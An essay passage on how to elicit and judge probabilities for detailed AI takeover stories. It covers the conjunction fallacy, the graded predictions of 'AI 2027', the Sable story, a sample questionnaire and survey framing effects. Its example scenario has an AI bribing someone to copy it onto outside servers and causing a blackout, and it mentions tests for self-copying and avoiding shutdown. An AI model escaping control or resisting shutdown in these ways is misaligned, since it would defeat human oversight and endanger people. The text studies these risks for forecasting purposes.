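The main difficulty is recruiting enough people. In the 2023 survey, 47% of those who got the broadest question gave a probability of at least 10%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 47% to 57%, researchers would need about 390 people in each group. For a rise to 51%, which the added cause produced in that survey, they would need about 2,450 in each. The audience of one lecture would be too small, but Hoes and Gilardi recruited more than enough people for four groups of 2,450.

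We can't be confident about how reading a takeover story changes people's estimates. The forecasters in Istanbul gave a much higher probability when the question mentioned an invasion, but Kahneman and Hertwig found no effect when people judged one clearly worded description by itself. A takeover story is also much longer than anything in those experiments. A story of ten thousand words has more details that could convince a reader, but also more that she might find silly.

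### AI 2027

Two long takeover stories reached a wide audience in 2025, and their authors have explained how they want people to read them. The first was *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April. When he introduced it, Kokotajlo said the group was highly uncertain but hoped the story would "rhyme with reality". A footnote quoted in *SE Gyges' response to AI 2027* says that the story is a prediction, not a recommendation, and that the group hopes it won't come true.

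In an interview with Jasmine Sun about using scenarios for both finding the truth and advocacy, Kokotajlo also said the group hoped many other people would write their own. The two purposes can conflict, because someone trying to persuade has a reason to leave out the delays and dead ends that seem likely, which someone trying to find the truth should include.

*AI 2027* has two endings, only one of which is a takeover, and it gives no overall probability for either. Its authors' forecasts moved further from its dates during 2025. By February 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding was 2029 and his co-author Eli Lifland's was in the early 2030s, compared with 2027 in the story. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, published by MIRI, the institute Soares leads, notes that nobody associated with the scenario gives more than a 95% chance to transformative AI within twenty years. A reader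 who remembers only the scenario's title could easily think they were more certain.

Critics used the conjunction argument almost at once. Marcus multiplied the probabilities of eight unlikely events. Another critic argued that many different things each have to happen the way the group expects, and that if any one of them happens differently, more slowly or less impressively, the later events become more and more unlikely.

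Like Marcus's calculation, this objection is stronger against the story with its specific dates than against the idea of a takeover. If the leading company has a smaller lead than expected, for example, much the same things could happen to several companies at once. The group in effect answers that it never expected every detail to be right, so it had to find another way to decide whether the story was coming true.

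#### Grading the predictions

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) explains its method in a footnote. The writer describes a concrete path, waits, and then checks whether events are roughly on track or "veering off in a different direction entirely". If they are on track, the writer works out how fast they are moving compared with the story and adjusts the forecast. Under this method, the story is wrong only if events change direction, not if they happen later than predicted.

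By that measure, the group found that progress on its numerical predictions for 2025 was at about 65% of the predicted pace, and that most of its other predictions were on track. Some of the details were:

| | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on a coding test, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annual revenue rate | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
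| Leading company's lead over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The 65% depends on how the predictions are scored and combined. Averaging the individual predictions without first grouping them into categories gives 75%. The group prefers the lower figure because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which it considers less important than what AI can do. Progress in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete was either slightly ahead of the forecast or a third behind it, depending on which version of the forecast is used, because the group's original graph contained an error.

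If progress continued at 65% of the story's pace, the rapid improvement the story sets in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The group expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Soon afterwards, it moved some of its forecasts earlier again. *AI 2027 Tracker* reports that Kokotajlo's median for automated coding went from late 2029 to mid-2028.

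That tracker is an independent attempt to grade 53 of the scenario's predictions a year after publication. It lists 14 as confirmed, 3 as ahead of schedule, 10 as on track, 4 as behind, 13 as emerging and 9 as impossible to test yet. Its author counts the first three groups together, which makes 27 out of 53, or 51%. The same grades would give 26% if only confirmed predictions were counted, or 87% if the author's count were kept but emerging and untestable predictions were left out of the total.

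None of them is the share that matters if a scenario is read strictly, with every condition required to hold. By that standard, *AI 2027* was already false in mid-2025, when the best score on the coding test was ten points too low. Nobody reads it that way, and it would be silly to. But people who call a story's probability tiny because it has so many conditions are using the strict standard, and they can be right even if others, using a much looser one, are also right that the story is coming true.

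Kokotajlo also earned his reputation under the looser standard. When he introduced *AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander wrote that *What 2026 looks like* could pass for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the years it covered. That is high praise for a forecast made in 2021, but a garbled history contains mistakes, and a fair judge would have to decide how many were acceptable before knowing what they were.

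In its essay, MIRI says we should expect *AI 2027* to look too fast in hindsight, because it left out some unlikely event that happened anyway. Suppose ten independent events could each delay progress, and each has a 10% chance of happening. A writer who considers them one at a time will leave out every one, since each probably won't happen. But there is a 65% chance that at least one will. A story made entirely of likely steps is therefore likely to be too fast, even if its author judged every step correctly.

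The grades so far also provide very little evidence about takeover. Both endings follow from the same early chapters, so no prediction about 2025 can favour one over the other. Success in the early chapters also wouldn't do much to raise the probability of takeover in general. If a reader gives takeover a 12% chance, and thinks the early predictions had a 60% chance of doing this well if takeover is coming and a 50% chance if it isn't, their success should raise her estimate only to 14%. A reader who has watched a forecaster get revenues and coding agents right may well feel that he deserves more trust about the ending than this calculation supports.

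### The story of Sable

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), Yudkowsky and Soares tell a story about an AI called Sable. They expect its details to be wrong but are confident in its outcome.

The central claim of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quoted in Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics*, is that everyone will die if any company or group, anywhere on the planet, builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques. The claim specifies no particular company, method or date, so it has very few burdensome details. It is also conditional, which means someone could agree with it completely and still think extinction unlikely if she expected governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

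*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* treats human extinction as close to certain if someone builds superintelligence with current methods. Applying the conjunction argument to the book's Sable story doesn't weaken that claim, because the claim rests on different routes leading to the same outcome, not on the story. Bentham's Bulldog instead applied the argument to the outcome itself.

Other reviewers had complaints about the book that are hard to address together, because one wanted less story and another wanted more detail, though probably not more story detail. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* called the book a blend of "third-rate sci-fi", low-grade technical analysis and bad geopolitics. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* called it vague and its argument completely abstract. That reviewer had hoped for a detailed explanation of how AI systems work and why they might be dangerous.

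A more serious problem is that the book is hard to prove wrong. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists a critique by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu called *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. Declining to predict details does make a story harder to falsify. When the AI Futures Project got a coding score wrong by ten points, anyone could see the error, and the group changed its forecasts. But if AI companies do nothing that resembles the story of Sable, Yudkowsky and Soares can say they never expected that story to come true.

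## How to ask for the probability of a detailed takeover story

By the middle of 2025, *AI 2027* was false on a strict reading and roughly on track on a loose one. It would therefore be pointless to ask for its probability without saying which reading to use, and the same goes for any detailed takeover story. A careful questionnaire can settle this, and can also catch some of the errors that experiments and surveys have found. It might have eight steps:

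| Step | Error it guards against | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Mark each detail of the story as a condition or an illustration | Respondents judge different versions of the story | The writer has to give up some details |
| 2. Ask how likely takeover is by any route, before showing the story | The story changes the estimate it should be compared with | People may cling to their first answer |
| 3. Have respondents write down what they assumed | Equal numbers hide different questions | Slow to write and slow to read |
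| 4. Show the story and ask how likely it is that every condition holds | People judge only the ending | The answer may reflect how good the story is |
| 5. Ask what share of takeovers would follow the story and what share would happen by some other route | The story comes out likelier than takeover | People give too little to "other" |
| 6. Ask about each condition, given the ones before it | One overall impression hides where people disagree | Many more questions, and a pull towards moderate answers |
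| 7. Show respondents any inconsistency and let them revise | Contradictory answers | Some will change a number just to make the message go away |
| 8. Give random groups different wordings | An effect of wording looks like a belief | More respondents |

Marking the details can be uncomfortable for the writer, because each detail that becomes an illustration makes the story more probable but less specific. In the story about the Chinese company, the bribed engineer and the blackout, the writer may want to keep the bribe, which explains how the AI got out, but not care whether an engineer or a cleaner took it.

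Written assumptions can explain answers that would otherwise look bizarre. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked 22 people how their estimates of an AI catastrophe by 2100 would change if the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. Ten thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely, and four saw no connection. A participant with the pseudonym Vincent gave catastrophe a 60% chance with the growth and 14% without it, because growth on that scale would show that AI was very powerful. Stella gave 1% with the growth and 20% without it. She had noticed that the question's rules excluded anything produced by AI outside human control, so she thought the growth would show that people could control powerful AI. Without these explanations, a researcher might have concluded that Vincent and Stella disagreed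 about economics.

Asking what share of all takeovers would follow the story is a simple way to prevent the conjunction fallacy. A share can't be more than 100%, so multiplying it by the probability of takeover can't give a number larger than that probability. Asking for a share also lets people count cases, which reduced the error in some of the experiments with the Linda problem. The share will probably still be too high, since people neglect causes that a list doesn't name, including those grouped under "some other route".

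The safest way to do the sixth step is to start with the takeover, then ask about the details on the assumption that it has happened. This avoids mistaking the chance of takeover after an escape for the chance of the whole story, which is easy to do when following the order of events. Most people would find that order more natural, though, and reasoning backwards from an effect to its causes is harder.

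### A sample questionnaire

Here is the procedure applied to that story:

1. How likely is it that AI systems will gain control over humanity's future against human wishes by 2100, by any route? Count a takeover even if nobody dies, but not if people regain control within ten years.
2. What did you assume about how AI will develop and what governments will do?
3. Please read the story. It counts as true if AI takes over by 2100, a Chinese company trained the system responsible, the system bribed someone to copy it onto outside servers, and it shut down power grids in at least one country. The other details are illustrations. How likely is the story to come true?
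4. Imagine 100 futures in which AI takes over by 2100. In how many does the story come true, and in how many does AI take over by some other route?
5. Suppose that AI does take over by 2100. How likely is it that a Chinese company trained the system? If one did, how likely is it that the system bribed its way out? If both are true, how likely is it that it shut down power grids?
6. Now that you have read the story, how likely is AI takeover by 2100, by any route?

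Suppose a respondent called Ruth answers 4% to the first question and 20% to the third. She says 10 in 100 takeovers would follow the story. She gives the separate conditions probabilities of 30%, 40% and 25%, which multiply to 3%. Her answer to the last question is still 4%.

Ruth's answers give three estimates for the story: 20% directly, 0.4% from the share (10% of 4%) and 0.12% from the separate conditions (3% of 4%). The last two differ by a factor of more than three, and the 20% is inconsistent with her 4% for takeover by any route. The questionnaire should point out this inconsistency without suggesting which number to change: "You gave the story a 20% chance and takeover by any route a 4% chance. The story includes a takeover, so it can't be the more likely of the two. Which answer would you change, and why?"

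A computer could remove the contradiction by setting both numbers to their average, 12%, but that would mean every AI takeover follows this one story, which Ruth plainly doesn't believe. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), a paper on forecasts by AI models, makes the same objection to purely arithmetical fixes. If two forecasts are inconsistent, at least one is wrong, but working out which requires the evidence and reasoning behind them.

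Ruth explains that she took the escape and the blackout for granted and judged only whether takeover would follow, so her 20% was a conditional probability. She also looks back at her assumptions and finds she had written that an AI would have to hack its way out of a company. She had never considered that it could simply pay someone. After thinking about how easily it could do so, she raises her estimate for takeover to 6%. She also decides that an AI willing to bribe people would be more likely to attack power grids than she had said. Her answers now look like this:

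| | First answer | Revised answer |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover by any route | 4% | 6% |
| The story, asked directly | 20% | 0.3% |
| The story's share of takeovers | 10 in 100 | 5 in 100 |
| Chinese company, given takeover | 30% | 30% |
| Bribe, given the above | 40% | 40% |
| Blackout, given the above | 25% | 40% |
| The story, calculated from the share | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| The story, calculated from the conditions | 0.12% | 0.29% |

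She can still use her original 20% as a check. If takeover has a 20% chance once a Chinese company's AI has bribed its way out and caused a blackout, and the whole story has a 0.3% chance, then the bribe and the blackout must have about a 1.5% chance of happening. If that seems far too low to her, she needs to revise her estimates further.

Ruth's revised answers are consistent, but they may still be inaccurate. Researchers should also keep her first answers, because an official who had shown her the story and asked only one question would have heard 20%.

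In *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), skilled forecasters also often began by giving conditional forecasts that broke the conjunction rule. The survey automatically checked their answers and prompted them to revise any that broke it. Rosenberg's team made similar checks.

After asking people to revise, Rosenberg and colleagues dropped only 6 of 647 sets of forecasts for inconsistency, and another 7 because they implied that a catastrophe was certain or impossible if some event didn't happen. They took this as a sign that the participants were competent and had made a few honest mistakes. That seems fair, but the participants had spent weeks on the subject, and the check is weak. Ruth would have passed it if she had given takeover 6% and the story 5.9%. The question about shares would have revealed the problem, unless she really thought that 98 out of 100 takeovers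 would involve a bribe and a blackout.

### Percentages or odds

All of Ruth's probabilities are percentages, and this choice could matter more than anything else in the questionnaire. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity and put some of the same questions to 912 college graduates. Their median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample instead filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The medians were then 1 in 15 million and 1 in 30 million, which are 750,000 and 600,000 times lower than the percentages.

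The follow-up asked for odds instead of percentages, and it also showed people ten examples of probabilities before they answered. These included a 1 in 2 chance that a coin lands tails, a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning and a 1 in 10 million chance that a random newborn becomes president of the United States. Someone who thinks extinction is less likely than a given baby becoming president will write a number above 10 million. To help separate the effects of the format and the examples, a study could ask some people for percentages after showing them rare events, and others for odds after showing them common ones, such as rolling a five.

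The format itself may affect the answer, because people mostly see odds used for lotteries and lightning, and percentages for elections and rain. Someone who considers AI extinction possible but absurdly unlikely may write "1%" when asked for a percentage and "1 in a million" when asked for odds, and mean the same thing by both.

An employee of the Institute thought the effect would be smaller for the tournament's experts, who already had views on the subject, and for superforecasters, who are used to working with probabilities. A critic replied that an effect of six orders of magnitude could be much smaller in these groups and still be large. If asking for odds lowered the experts' estimates by a factor of only a thousand, their 3% for extinction caused by AI would become about 1 in 33,000. Until someone has tested this on experts, a survey's estimate of a small risk is too uncertain to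 quote to the nearest percentage point.

A questionnaire could show each respondent her answer both as a percentage and as "1 in N", and ask whether she still agrees with it. Ruth would see that her 0.3% is about 1 in 330. Comparisons with other events might also help, but they should include both more likely and less likely ones, since the choice of examples may have moved the earlier answers.

It would also be wise not to show people earlier estimates. The background material for the tournament's question on AI listed seven, four of them exactly 5%. One reader suspected that this had kept the experts close to 5%. Nothing in the tournament can confirm that, but the organizers would have lost little by leaving out the list.

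People have trouble judging small probabilities even when the format stays the same. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, point out that people tend to give a tiny probability too much weight when a question draws attention to it, and otherwise to ignore it. They recommend practice with probabilities below 1%, and breaking an unlikely event into steps so that forecasters make fewer estimates in that range. Ruth's questionnaire breaks the story into steps. She can choose between 30% and 40% for a Chinese company much more easily than between 0.3% and 0.03% for the whole story.

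Smaller changes of wording may also matter, and it is hard to guess which ones will. In one survey about human extinction, people gave much the same answers whether the question said that humans would "go extinct" or "be wiped out". But the review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists large framing effects among the weaknesses of expert surveys. Asking about worry instead of probability can also change the results. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, and the risk of overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked eighth of 24 as a top concern but twentieth for severity. Part of the difference may come from who answered, since the experts rated severity only for the risks they knew about.

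### What researchers have tried

The Institute's conditional trees are the best-developed way to break a question about AI catastrophe into parts. A forecaster estimates the probability of the final outcome, then names earlier events that would change that estimate. McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and 3 superforecasters, and turned their suggestions into 75 questions that a judge could settle. The final outcome in their study was the human population falling below 5,000 before 2100 with AI as a direct cause.

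The researchers measured how informative each question was by how much a forecaster would expect its answer to change her estimate of the probability of extinction. A question scores well only if the event has a real chance of happening and would change that estimate. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock give the example of a tree that starts with whether the Red Sox win the World Series, which could happen but has no bearing on AI. A nuclear attack would be very informative, but it is too unlikely for the question to be much use.

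Eight forecasters judged a selection of the new questions and ten of the most popular AI questions on forecasting websites. Among questions that will have an answer by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative (p = .025). Chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in 40. One of the best new questions was whether, by 2030, AI systems will stop a substantial number of people in some country from voting, moving about freely or using their own money. If that happened, the forecasters' average estimate for extinction would be about 13 times as high. Among questions with later deadlines, the new ones were eleven times as informative, but that result was not statistically significant.

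The comparison slightly favours the new questions. The same eight people had already quickly rated all 75, and the researchers used those ratings to help choose which to study further, whereas they chose the website questions for their popularity. Some of the advantage may therefore come from picking questions that these eight people happened to find informative. The measure also depends on how much forecasters *expect* to change their minds, and nobody will know before 2030 whether they do.

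McCaslin and colleagues consider the amount of work the main drawback. The method took more than 20 interviews, and the experts were much keener to suggest questions than to forecast the answers. For four of the best questions, the superforecasters also judged all 16 combinations of yes and no answers. A story with ten conditions has 1,024 combinations, so a questionnaire has to list only the combination in the story and group the rest into a single category.

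#### The sceptics and the concerned

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion and rewards for persuasive arguments in the 2022 tournament moved neither the specialists nor the superforecasters much towards the other side. In 2023, the Institute tried again with 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk, mostly superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned about it. They spent eight weeks reading, arguing and looking for questions that would explain their disagreement. The median sceptic put in 80 hours, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

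The sceptics' median for an AI catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Some of the concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed this to growing attention to AI risk from politicians and the public, not to anything the sceptics had said. The best question found for bringing the groups together was whether evaluators would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown, but the answer was expected to close only about 5% of the gap.

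The project found that the groups disagreed less about whether AI will do great harm than about when. When Rosenberg's team asked about the next thousand years and included large falls in population and well-being, the median probabilities were 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group. The median year in which participants expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450 for the sceptics and 2045 for the concerned group. A questionnaire that only asks about 2100 will record this as a disagreement about whether takeover will happen at all. Adding a second date would be easy.

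#### Risk models

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project tried to map every question that bears on whether AI will cause a catastrophe, and how the answers depend on each other. Its report ran to 147 pages, and one of its researchers says the map was very complicated and still incomplete when they published it. He recommends starting from the decision instead. An official should first work out at what probability she would act differently. If she would pay for the same safeguards at any risk between 1% and 10%, she doesn't need to know which of Ruth's estimates, 4% or 6%, is closer to the truth, and nobody needs to break the estimate down further.

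Recent work on narrower risks has followed this advice more closely. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), each expert first works alone and gives an estimate with a written reason. The experts then discuss where they differ and give a second estimate, and the researchers combine the results. Nobody has to agree or change an answer. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) follows the same procedure and says the discussion is partly meant to clear up ambiguous language, which would have helped Stella and Vincent before they gave their numbers.

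That paper covers a single step in a chain, which is whether a criminal group with help from an AI model can develop malware and use it. The researchers showed cybersecurity experts the hardest task the model could solve on a standard test, then asked for the probability of that step. An expert can reason from a specific task to what a criminal could do with a model that solves it. It would be much harder to find a test whose results an expert could use to estimate how likely an AI is to bribe an engineer and get away with it.

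Even narrow models require a lot of answers. For one model of ransomware attacks on small firms, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) needed 50 estimates from each expert, covering ten factors at five levels of AI ability. Each estimate included a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, a level of confidence and a written reason. To save time, the researchers left out factors that already had a probability of at least 85% without AI, since AI could raise them only slightly. A takeover questionnaire could similarly skip conditions that the rest of the story nearly guarantees. It shouldn't count them as certain, though, because five conditions at 85% each multiply to 44%.

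*Scalable Delphi* (2026) examines whether AI models, which don't tire of answering questions, can stand in for a panel of experts. Their answers would still need the same checks. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested whether seven leading models' probabilities for an event were consistent with the ones they gave for the separate cases in which it could happen. The most consistent model did about 4.5 times as well as the least consistent, and persistent inconsistency was a sign that an answer was wrong. Models that reasoned at greater length were no more consistent. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) asked models to forecast the next day's return on a financial asset. Adding information to the question sometimes made their answers less consistent, and averaging repeated answers helped only a little.

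### The whole or its parts?

When a respondent's direct estimate differs from the product of her separate ones, as the superforecasters' did for Carlsmith's premises, whoever uses the estimates has to decide which to believe. The sceptics and the concerned group would probably disagree about this too. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project, the concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments helped much in predicting the future.

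Readers of the summary argued about what this meant. One suggested that the concerned group had no choice, because anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen, while a sceptic can point out that nothing like it has happened before. Another agreed but said that long, complicated arguments about the future are still usually wrong. A third noted that the concerned group's summary of its own position began much like Soares's objection to Carlsmith, by saying that *survival* requires many things to go right. Counting the steps in each side's argument therefore won't settle the disagreement.

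How much weight to give a respondent's direct estimate, and how much to give the product of her estimates for each step, should depend on whether the question is about a specific scenario or an outcome. For the probability of a specific takeover story, the product deserves more weight. The story is by definition a list of conditions, so multiplying their conditional probabilities leaves nothing out, and other routes to takeover don't count. The direct estimate is also the one a vivid story can distort most. For the probability of takeover by any route, the direct estimate deserves more weight, provided she gives it before she reads the story. The steps usually describe only one route, and even a careful respondent will struggle to list the others, but her direct estimate can allow for routes she hasn't named.

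Separate estimates can still be wrong, even for stories, because people may give numbers that are too moderate or miss a connection between two conditions, as Ruth did with the bribe and the blackout. McCaslin and colleagues warn that nobody knows how accurate people's conditional forecasts are, and say they find such forecasts hard to make themselves.

Researchers could test both methods on stories that come true or fail within a year, such as one in which a law passes, a company delays a product because of it, and the company's share price falls. They could randomly assign people to give direct or separate estimates for many such stories and see which estimates were more accurate. The result might not carry over to AI takeover, but it would be more evidence than is available now.

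For events decades away, Karger and colleagues propose having teams of good forecasters predict each other's median answers, so that each team can learn within days how well it did. This should discourage careless answers, but as they admit, two teams can agree because they share a misconception. If both teams find a takeover story more convincing than they should, each will accurately predict the other's inflated estimate.

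### What precise definitions leave out

Even a consistent forecast can be about the wrong event. The Institute's strict definition of an existential catastrophe covered only extinction or a collapse in which the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years.

The critic who wanted the Institute to count takeovers that leave people alive estimated that its definition covers only about a quarter of the existential catastrophes he expects from AI takeover. He thinks a takeover would normally make the economy grow enormously. AI systems might leave humanity a billionth of the available resources, but that could still support a very large population.

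A looser definition can include too much. The Institute's question about whether AI will displace humans as the main force shaping the future comes closer to what people mean by takeover. But the answer would also be yes if people chose to follow the advice of AI systems they trusted and were delighted with the results. The Institute agreed that the question was highly imperfect and asked for better ones.

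Changing the definition doesn't always resolve the disagreement. When the Institute asked about the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years, the sceptics' median was 1%, about eight times their estimate for an existential catastrophe, but the concerned group's median was 32%.

Karger and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between rigour and relevance and recommend asking both kinds of question. For a takeover story, the questioner would ask for the probability of takeover in the broad sense, and then for the share of those takeovers that would also meet the strict definition. If Ruth agreed with the critic that the share is a quarter, she would give 6% for takeover and 1.5% for takeover that ends in extinction or collapse.

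The strict definition is less rigorous than it looks, because nobody will be around to confirm that a collapse has lasted a million years. An official who wants to prevent AI takeover should ask the broad question first and accept that people will sometimes disagree about whether a takeover has happened.
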